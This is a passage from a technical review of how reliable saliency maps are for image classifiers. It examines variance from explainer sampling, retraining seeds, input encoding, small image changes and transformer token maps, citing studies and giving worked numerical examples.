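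They also looked at average behaviour. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true local direction between 25% and 50% of the time under the conditions they set. In experiments with MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks per dataset and used attributions to predict whether changing one pixel would raise the output, and whether it would affect the output much. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance, although the last three, which are local methods, sometimes did much better on tabular data with few features. The image tests concern single pixels, whose effects are usually tiny, so they do not show that the maps are equally uninformative about a whole watermark.

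Querying the network directly avoids the problem. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, the user can vary the feature at random and run the network each time. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ queries can give perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

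where $\delta$ is the size of the neighbourhood and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that matters. For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for a watermark of ten pixels they estimate roughly 20,000 queries. A user who already suspects a particular tag needs far fewer, because comparing the outputs with and without the tag is enough. A saliency map is most useful before that stage, as a source of suspicions to test, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues used theirs.

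*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when several networks fit the data equally well, no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features. The toy networks $f$ and $g$ from the discussion of retraining variance illustrate the conflict, because integrated gradients rank pixel 1 first in $f$ and pixel 2 first in $g$. A faithful ranking of the two pixels would therefore change if retraining produced $g$ instead of $f$, while any fixed order would be wrong for one of the networks. To be both stable and faithful, a ranking must leave the two pixels unordered.

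## One network and one image, but different maps

Saliency maps of the same image can differ even when the network is the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran LIME on 1,735 ImageNet photographs with five random seeds and changed nothing else. Maps of the same photograph had an average SSIM of 0.59 for a GoogLeNet network and 0.56 for a ResNet-50, where identical maps score 1. This is explainer variance, and more random draws reduce it. But a map also depends on the user's settings, on how the software encodes brightness, and on differences in the image too small to see.

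### What the methods draw at random

SmoothGrad draws noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that gradient maps look grainy because the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. Their method adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradient maps of the noisy copies:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

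They found that a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values generally worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

RISE draws masks. It defines the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the network's average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues estimate this from $N$ masks:

$$\hat S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

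Here $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it, and $p$ is the probability of showing it, set to one half. They draw each mask on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarge it with soft edges and shift it at random. They use 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

The formula divides by the expected number of masks that show the pixel, not the actual number, and this alone makes the map grainy. If a network gave an output of 0.9 for every masked image, the correct map would be flat. But with 8,000 hard-edged masks, the estimate for each pixel would have a standard deviation of $0.9/\sqrt{8000}$, or about 0.01, because some pixels would be visible more often than others by chance. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling makes some RISE maps noisy.

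LIME hides superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar properties. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes the default procedure, which can be summarised in four steps.

1. Divide the image into $d$ superpixels with a segmentation algorithm.
2. Draw $n$ random vectors $z$ of zeros and ones. For each vector, make a copy $x_z$ of the image in which every superpixel with $z_j = 0$ has its mean colour throughout.
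3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Fit a linear function $g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$ to the outputs, giving a larger weight $\pi(z)$ to copies with fewer hidden superpixels.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z_i)\,\big(g(z_i) - f(x_{z_i})\big)^2$$

plus a penalty on large coefficients. Every pixel in superpixel $j$ then receives the attribution $\beta_j$. With equal weights, no penalty and each superpixel hidden half the time, $\beta_j$ approaches the average output with the superpixel visible minus the average output with it hidden.

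SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the attribution of feature $j$ among $d$ features as

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big), \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of other features, called coalitions. The features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the rest take theirs from a background example $Z$. An image with 50 superpixels has about $10^{15}$ coalitions, so software samples them and often samples the background examples too.

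The product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a black background shows the effect. Pixel 1 contributes 0 when added before pixel 2 and 1 when added after it, so its Shapley value is 0.5. A program that draws one order at random returns either 0 or 1, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5.

### How many draws are enough

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be independent draws of one pixel's attribution, each with variance $s^2$. Independence makes the covariances zero, so the variance of their average is

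$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(a_i) = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

The standard error is therefore $s/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

Ranking two pixels by attribution is harder than estimating the attribution of one, because both averages contain error. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2s^2/n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single draw and $n$ is the number of draws per average. The table assumes that $s = 0.2$ and that the true attributions differ by 0.02.

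| Draws per pixel | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking the pixels wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 16% |
| 800 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 3,200 | 0.005 | 0.003% |

Fifty copies may be enough to make a SmoothGrad map look smooth, but here they would put nearly a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

In practice each noisy copy gives a draw for every pixel, so the errors of two pixels can have a correlation $\rho$. The variance of the difference is then $2s^2(1-\rho)/n$. With $\rho = 0.5$, 400 draws give the same variance as 800 draws with independent errors. In the SHAP example the two attributions add up to 1 in every draw, so $\rho = -1$ and the same variance takes twice as many draws as it would with independent errors.

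Users rarely know $s$ in advance, so *S-LIME* (2021) proposes a statistical procedure that determines during the run how many altered copies a stable explanation needs.

### Measured agreement between runs

Lindl and colleagues made ten LIME maps for each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed. They used Kendall's $W$ to measure how well the maps agreed on the order of the ten strongest superpixels. $W$ is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement, and it averaged 0.889. For $m$ rankings, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, which gives 0.88 here.

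This looks much better than the SSIM values of 0.56 and 0.59, but SSIM compares the whole map, including weak superpixels whose order and sign depend largely on chance. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020), in *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*, found the same contrast between strong and weak regions in eight pathology images with four seeds each. Where the average LIME weight exceeded 0.5, the standard deviation was at most about 0.3 times the average. In some regions with weights near zero, it was larger than the average. Each of their maps typically combined a few dozen segmentations, so single LIME maps would probably vary more.

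Averaging scores over a dataset hides most of this variation between maps. In three runs of RISE on ResNet-50, the deletion score had a standard deviation of only 0.0005. The errors of individual maps largely cancel when the score is averaged over many photographs, so it doesn't show how far to trust the map of any one photograph.

### Choices that more draws cannot settle

More draws bring an estimate closer to its limit, but the settings determine what the limit is. For SmoothGrad, the order of averaging and differentiating can be swapped:

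$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad thus converges to the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, in which the output for each image is an average over its noisy surroundings. Another noise level means another function. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin\big(200\,(x_2 - 0.5)\big)$$

Pixel 2 can never change this score by more than 0.02, yet at $x_2 = 0.5$ its derivative is 2, twice that of pixel 1. SmoothGrad's limit for pixel 2 is $2e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$, which is 1.21 for $\sigma = 0.005$, 0.27 for $\sigma = 0.01$ and practically zero for $\sigma = 0.1$. Each value is correct for pixel changes of about size $\sigma$. Some noisy copies also contain pixel values outside the valid range, which add persistent noise to the map, according to *AdaptGrad* (2024).

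Segmentation has a similar role in LIME. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. For each segmentation, they reran LIME with different samples and computed the average rank correlation between runs.

| Segmentation | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels (LIME's default) | 0.43 |
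| Text boxes combined with a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 |
| Boxes around the recognised text | 0.93 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the greater stability of some segmentations both to following the document's structure and to having fewer regions. The number of regions fits the results better, since the coarse grid was the most stable even though it ignores where the text is. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes another problem with having many regions. With 100 superpixels, the number hidden averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so almost no sample resembles the original image. The outputs then vary less between samples, which makes the fitted coefficients less informative.

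Segmentation also limits what a map can reveal. Many of these documents carry an identification code that a classifier can use as a shortcut to predict their type. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents. When the regions were text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. They attribute this to superpixels that merge the code with the background. If so, taking more samples would make the estimated rank more precise but would not correct it.

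Filling hidden regions with more realistic content can make repeated runs agree less. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out images and found that the predicted labels clustered in a few classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". Lindl and colleagues instead filled the hidden superpixels with realistic content from an image-generating network. This made the images more natural, but agreement between runs fell from 0.889 to 0.852, and to 0.723 with an older generator. One likely reason is that the content generated for one superpixel depends on which others are missing.

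Even occlusion, which involves no random sampling, requires such choices. Bansal and colleagues slid patches of five sizes over a picture of a tennis ball on a plain background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because none hid enough of the ball to affect the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

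### Explainer seeds and training seeds

Rerunning a whole pipeline may involve retraining the network as well as resampling the explanation. Hwang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for SHAP. Their main experiments used four tabular datasets on income, diabetes and credit risk rather than images. The datasets had 392 to 45,960 rows and 8 to 16 features, and the models ranged from decision trees to neural networks. One seed controlled training and another the choice of 100 background rows. They varied one seed at a time and compared all ten pairs among five explanations of each case.

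The training seed generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, while the explainer seed caused more on the two large ones. However, the explainer seed did not reliably control which coalitions SHAP sampled, so some sampling variation may have entered the comparison of training seeds. The experiment also did not combine every training seed with every explainer seed, so it does not estimate the two terms in the law of total variance.

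The amount of disagreement depended on the measure. The Euclidean distance between explanations almost never exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues had calculated for randomised explanations. But for one neural network on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs, with the network unchanged. Small errors can reorder features that have similar attributions. Many pixels also have similar attributions, so their rankings are probably at least as fragile, but these experiments did not measure that.

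Replacing the 100 randomly chosen background rows with 100 cluster centres made the runs agree much more closely, but on the same credit dataset it also moved the explanations three to eight times further from those computed with the full training set as background.

### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, kept the network's behaviour fixed and changed how the software encodes the image. They trained a network on MNIST digits with brightness from 0 to 1, then built a second one for the same digits with brightness from −1 to 0. A unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$. Adding a constant array $m$ to every image raises this by $w^\top m$, and subtracting $w^\top m$ from the bias restores the original value:

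$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

All later activations are then equal, so both networks make the same predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline did not. For example, suppose the score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the image is (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one. Gradient times input gives (2, 0). If we subtract 1 from each pixel, the image becomes (0, −1) and the function becomes $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$. The score is still 2 and the gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input now gives (0, −1).

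Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods which fail this test are unreliable, but this is too strong for integrated gradients. A zero baseline is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps correctly describe changes from different baselines. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black baseline in both encodings, the maps agreed. They then made the maps disagree again by adding a chequered pattern to every image but not to the baseline. Shifting the baseline together with the images leaves $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path unchanged, so integrated gradients then pass the test for any constant shift.

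The objection is stronger against gradient times input and LRP, because their reference value of zero is built into the formula and users may not notice it. Software commonly subtracts the average colour from photographs before classifying them. Zero then represents the average colour, so a gradient-times-input map is blank wherever the photograph has that colour.

### Small changes to the image

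In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) altered individual images too slightly for a person to notice. The predicted label stayed the same, but the saliency map changed.

The sine function above has this property. Brightening pixel 2 from 0.5 by $\pi/200$, about four of the 255 steps between black and white, leaves the score unchanged but changes the derivative from 2 to −2. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the pixel about −0.005 both before and after the change. Smilkov and colleagues observed similar fluctuations in a real network. They moved one photograph gradually towards a noisy copy that looked the same to a person. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel rose and fell sharply.

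An experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that the network, rather than the saliency method, is responsible. They compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which had been trained on adversarially altered images. They added the same kind of noise to each photograph and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average for ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, so the noise left almost nothing of the original ranking. The saliency method and the noise were the same for both, so the difference came from the networks.

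On this evidence, an unstable gradient map can accurately describe a function whose slope changes over very short distances. Such a map is faithful for tiny changes in brightness but a poor guide to the effect of covering part of the image. Robust training makes the maps steadier, but it also produces a different and less accurate classifier. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 75.6% with ordinary training and 56.3% with robust training.

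SmoothGrad does not alter the network and describes how it responds to larger changes in the image, but its maps can mislead in another way. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies, the SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradient maps of the robust version, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. Someone comparing the two could wrongly infer that the ordinary network is also robust.

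Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, propose a score that rewards stability only where it seems appropriate. They flip, shift or recolour an image and check whether the predicted class changes. The map should change if the class does, and otherwise stay the same once any flip or shift is reversed. The score is the harmonic mean of the results on these two requirements, so a method that always returned the same map would get zero. Grad-CAM did best among seven methods on five datasets, although its maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes.

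However, a network can reach the same label from different evidence, so an unchanged class is weak grounds for expecting an unchanged map. A more direct check is to apply the intervention that matters to the user, such as covering a region with grey, to both versions of the image. If the score falls by the same amount in both but the region's attribution differs, at least one of the maps is unfaithful for that intervention. If the attribution and the fall in score both differ, the network depends on the region differently in the two images.

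## The same architecture trained many times

Retraining a network with a new random seed often changes its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the saliency map for the same photograph can highlight a different part of it. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images, and other random choices such as dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how strongly saliency maps depend on these choices. For one photograph of a golf ball, two ResNet-18 networks gave gradient maps with almost no overlap, though they chose this pair because the maps differed so much.

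### More draws or more networks

A small example separates retraining variance from explainer variance. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of four networks, whose mean attributions for one region of an image are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The saliency method also draws at random, and each draw has a variance of 0.04 around the network's mean. The average of the four means is 0.4, so the retraining variance is

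$$\frac{0.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.3^2}{4} = 0.05$$

and the total variance is 0.09. Averaging 100 draws on one network reduces the explainer variance to 0.0004, which leaves a total of 0.0504. The standard deviation falls only from 0.30 to 0.22. One draw from each of 100 separately trained networks would give an average with a variance of 0.09/100 = 0.0009. The number of maps is the same, but the second plan requires 100 training runs, so few people who publish a saliency map follow it.

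### Thirty networks of each kind

Woerl and colleagues trained VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels. They used 30 networks for each combination. The ResNet-18 networks in their main gradient experiment all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy on validation images. For each image they computed the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's attribution across the 30 networks, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

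$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

The average squared length of a single network's map is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. The share that comes from retraining is therefore $1/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$. The last column of the table shows this share for Imagenette, and its values are approximate because they are calculated from average ratios.

| Method (ResNet-18) | SNR, CIFAR-10 | SNR, Imagenette | Share from retraining, Imagenette |
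|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 15% |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 | 42% |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 67% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.68 | 68% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 | 70% |
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 74% |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 87% |

About three quarters of a gradient map's squared length thus comes from the training run. The ratio for an image was unrelated to how well the networks classified it, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a repeatable map.

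Differences between methods are harder to interpret. Woerl and colleagues treat every method as deterministic, so the figures for LIME and SHAP include any sampling noise in their maps, and SHAP may rank last partly because it used too few samples. Even maps of pure noise would have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, because the average of 30 such maps is not exactly zero. SHAP's lowest value, 0.25 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, is not far above this.

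Grad-CAM has an advantage when methods are compared by the ratio of mean to standard deviation, because it keeps only positive values, which cannot cancel when averaged. If each network returned random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, giving a ratio of 1.7 even though the maps were unrelated. Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods by SSIM on four photographs and found a similar ranking, so Grad-CAM's lead is probably real, but the ratio exaggerates it. Even Grad-CAM's maps sometimes differed enough between networks to suggest different interpretations.

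Woerl and colleagues call all of this variation initialisation noise for simplicity, but most of it remains when the initial weights are fixed. In a separate comparison of ResNet-18 networks, the gradient maps had an average ratio of 0.694 when both the initial weights and the order of training images varied, and 0.830 when every network started from the same weights. By the formula above, the share from retraining fell from 67% to 59%. If those starting weights were typical, fixing them removed about an eighth of the retraining variance.

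Changing the training recipe made little difference. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of a faster schedule had a ratio of 0.79, and replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation changed it from 0.694 to 0.702. The architecture mattered more. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, with 20 small networks per design, wider layers raised the ratio and more layers lowered it. Adding ReLU or max-pooling lowered it most. Without these nonlinear steps, training the simplest networks is a convex problem, so every run approaches the same best solution. Nonlinear networks have many good solutions, and small differences early in training can lead runs to different ones.

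### Why SmoothGrad does not remove the variation

SmoothGrad passes all its noisy copies of the image through the same network, so it only smooths that network's function. Smoothing the functions of two different networks does not make them equal. In the example with four networks, SmoothGrad can reduce the 0.04 but has no direct effect on the 0.05.

Blurring makes maps look cleaner, but the measurements show no consistent benefit to repeatability. It could have helped if the networks differed mainly in fine ripples. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, so the right baseline is integrated gradients alone. With SmoothGrad added, the ratio for ResNet-18 rose from 0.742 to 0.789 on CIFAR-10 and fell from 0.695 to 0.681 on Imagenette. For ResNet-101 on Imagenette, it fell from 0.577 to 0.470. The two methods were tested on different subsets of images, so the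 small differences mean little.

### Steadier maps for cloud prediction

*Reliability of Neural Networks as Diagnostic Tools for Information Extraction* (Wörl, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2023 study, repeats those results and adds a task with steadier maps. Wörl trained 40 networks to predict the pattern of clouds over a strip of the Pacific from humidity, temperature, wind and other atmospheric data. The networks differed only in their random initialisation and predicted about equally well. For humidity, temperature and cloud water content, the signal-to-noise ratio often exceeded 2. It was lower for wind, but the mean and standard deviation of the wind attributions were both small, which suggests that the networks made little use of wind.

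Wörl suggests that maps may be more stable when a network predicts quantities than when it chooses between classes. This cannot be established from the experiment, because the architecture, the data and the measure also changed. Wörl discarded the sign of each gradient before averaging over networks. For normally distributed noise with mean zero, this step raises the true ratio from 0 to $\sqrt{2/(\pi-2)}$, or about 1.3. Values above 2 still indicate agreement between networks, but comparing them with the 0.59 for photographs overstates the improvement.

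### Networks of nearly equal accuracy

Statisticians call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a pool $F$ of trained networks, where $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy in the pool and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{f \in F : \text{Acc}(f) \ge \text{Acc}^* - \varepsilon\}$$

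In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examined which random choices in training make the members of such a set disagree. They trained pools of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Only the initial weights varied in the first pool, only the order of the training images in the second, only the units that dropout switched off in the third, and all three in the fourth. They repeated this for four batch sizes, for a total of 1,600 networks per dataset.

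Accuracy hardly varied. With batches of 32 images, every pool averaged between 86.6% and 86.8% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. On Fashion-MNIST the averages lay between 92.9% and 93.1%. Individual predictions varied much more. In some CIFAR-10 sets, about half of the test images received different labels from at least two networks, while on Fashion-MNIST the figure was typically below 20%. An image counts if even one network labels it differently from the rest, so these figures are much higher than the disagreement between a typical pair.

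To compare saliency maps, Apicella and colleagues took the $k$ highest-ranked values in each map and computed the fraction that two networks shared:

$$S_k = \frac{|I_k(A) \cap I_k(B)|}{k}$$

Here $I_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked positions in network A's map. They compared two networks on an image only if both predicted the same class, since maps for different classes might differ for that reason alone. They used the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, and set $k$ to 5, 10, 20 and 25% of the values.

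Apicella and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on three tabular datasets. For these networks, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and varying the data order or the dropout gave more. The differences between these conditions were much smaller for the image networks. All four saliency methods gave similar trends. On images, the overlap barely changed as the accuracy tolerance rose from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so excluding the slightly less accurate networks does not make the remaining maps agree. They plot the overlaps without tabulating them, so their results show the order of the conditions more clearly than the size of the differences.

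They offer two possible reasons for the weak separation on images. The first is that 10% of a CIFAR-10 map is about 307 values, which makes accidental overlap more likely than in a table with few columns. But two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, whatever the number of features, and having more features only makes this overlap vary less. The second is that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features in every run. The experiment cannot test this because it used a different architecture for the tabular data. One of the tabular datasets also consists of images, which show digits at 8 by 8 pixels.

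The ResNet-18 comparison suggests a third reason. If fixing the initial weights removes only about an eighth of the variance, changing the data order alone makes the maps vary almost as much as changing both. The pools would then look similar whichever source the experimenter varied.

### Repeated training on medical images

In medicine, a map that changes after retraining could point a doctor to a different part of the scan. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) tested for such changes on two public collections of chest radiographs, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. They called a method repeatable if two separately trained InceptionV3 networks gave similar maps, and reproducible if an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121 trained on the same data did. They measured similarity with SSIM, using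 0.5 as a low reference level and networks trained specifically to outline or box the abnormality as a high one.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis from photographs of the retina, reports that the results varied considerably between saliency methods. An earlier short paper on the pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), describes Grad-CAM as highly agnostic to the architecture. Its maps are therefore reproducible across architectures, but their coarse, smooth grid tends to produce a high SSIM even when the two networks use different details within the same area.

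The glaucoma study varied the training data as well as the training run. It used seven saliency methods to compare networks trained on five different splits of the data. For VGG-19 and InceptionV3, the median correlation between maps from two splits was generally between 0 and 0.25. The medians were higher for ResNet-50 and Xception, and some individual correlations exceeded 0.5. Because the data and the training run changed together, the study could not determine which contributed more to the differences between maps.

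Agreement can be better at a coarser scale, since two networks can use the same brain region and still rank its individual pixels differently. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (Abrol, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained on 20 random splits of a large collection of brain scans consistently located informative features of the brain.

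### Equal outputs, opposite maps

In vision transformers, a saliency map can reverse even when the network's predictions do not change. A transformer represents each image patch by a list of numbers called a token. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and the last layer, or classification head, converts it into class scores. A popular shortcut applies the head to each patch's token as well and displays the scores as a map. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) asked whether such maps score the object higher than the background. They call a network aligned if this happens in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it happens in fewer than one third, and unexplainable in between.

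Published networks differ in how often the object scores higher than the background. It did so in 92.2% of images for the transformer DeiT-B but in only 1.4% for the smaller DeiT-S, although both classified more than 90% of the same images correctly.

Schaffer and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial images in which they had placed the evidence themselves. Each image was a 20-pixel-wide square of random noise with an 8-by-8-pixel object at a random position. They varied the difficulty and other settings, and trained every configuration with three seeds. The ratio of the object's variability to the background's had the strongest influence on the type of map, but networks with identical settings could still end up in different categories when only the seed changed.

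A simplified model shows how this is possible. Suppose patch $n$ contains evidence $e_n$ for a class and the class token contains none. The network adds $\alpha$ times the total evidence $E = \sum_n e_n$ to every token, and the head divides by $\alpha$. The class token's score is then $E$ for any $\alpha$, but the score of patch $n$ is $E + e_n/\alpha$. For an object patch with evidence 3 and two background patches with evidence 1 each, the scores are as follows.

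| $\alpha$ | Network's output | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.03 | 5.01 |

Schaffer and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer that classifies its images optimally. Different weights can make its map aligned, inverted or uninformative without changing its output for any image, so the training loss is the same in all three cases. The theorem shows that these solutions exist, but not which one a real training run will find. It also applies only to maps computed from the network's internal tokens. Gradient and occlusion maps depend only on the outputs, so they would be the same in all three cases.

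### An unreliable method or different networks

When a map changes after retraining, either the method is unreliable or the new network relies on different pixels. The transformer theorem describes a clear case of an unreliable method, since the maps differ even though the networks do exactly the same thing.

The occlusion results of Apicella and colleagues support the other reading. If two networks have different occlusion maps, covering the same patch affects their scores differently, so they rely on different evidence for that intervention. But many patches may have almost equal effects, and tiny differences can then change which of them rank highest. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

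The evidence from gradients is weaker, because the gradient maps of two networks can differ merely through ripples that never affect a prediction.

An experimenter can decide between the readings for a given method by applying the same intervention to every network. After averaging out the explainer's sampling noise, the experimenter changes one region of the image in the way the attribution is supposed to describe, and records how far each network's score falls. The table shows two possible outcomes for the four networks from the example.

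| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution of the region | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fall in score if the networks really differ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fall in score if the method is unreliable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Real results would probably lie between these extremes. Across many networks, the squared correlation between attributions and drops in score would then estimate how much of the variance from retraining reflects real differences in behaviour.

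An experimenter can test whole maps by exchanging them between networks. If networks A and B rely on different pixels and the maps are faithful, deleting the pixels that A's map ranks highest should lower A's score faster than deleting those that B's map ranks highest, and the reverse should hold for B. If both maps lower each network's score equally fast, the disagreement between them has no bearing on what the networks do. The choice of fill for the deleted pixels matters, as in any deletion test, but the fill is the same for both maps. Neither Woerl and colleagues nor Apicella and colleagues ran this test.

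### What an averaged map describes

Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks. The noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, so they estimate that 30 networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times and 50 networks about 7 times. They expect averaging to raise the ratio well above 1 for every method. SHAP's lowest ratio, 0.25, is a likely exception. Removing the part that pure noise would contribute lowers it to about 0.17, which 30 networks would raise only to just under 1.

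For some methods, the averaged map is the exact map of a combined model. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove this for the gradient, integrated gradients and LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks. For the gradient it follows from the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla f_m(x) = \nabla\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x)\Big)$$

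The averaged map thus explains an ensemble that averages the outputs of its $M$ members. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the maps must explain probabilities rather than scores. Averaged Grad-CAM maps may not explain the ensemble, because Grad-CAM discards negative values separately in each network.

Averaging the integrated gradients maps of the two toy networks $f$ and $g$ from the discussion of retraining variance gives a map that is correct for their ensemble but wrong for each network. At (1, 1), the maps are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and their average is (0.75, 0.75). Blackening pixel 1 lowers the ensemble's score by 0.75, but it lowers the score of $f$ by 1 and that of $g$ by 0.5.

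Whether to average therefore depends on the purpose. A hospital checking the network it has installed needs that network's own map, however unusual. Woerl and colleagues instead consider a scientist who trains classifiers to find out which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. For this scientist the individual network is only a tool, and a feature that appears in one training run out of thirty is a poor basis for a hypothesis. Averaging removes the random differences between runs but leaves any bias they share because of their architecture or training data.

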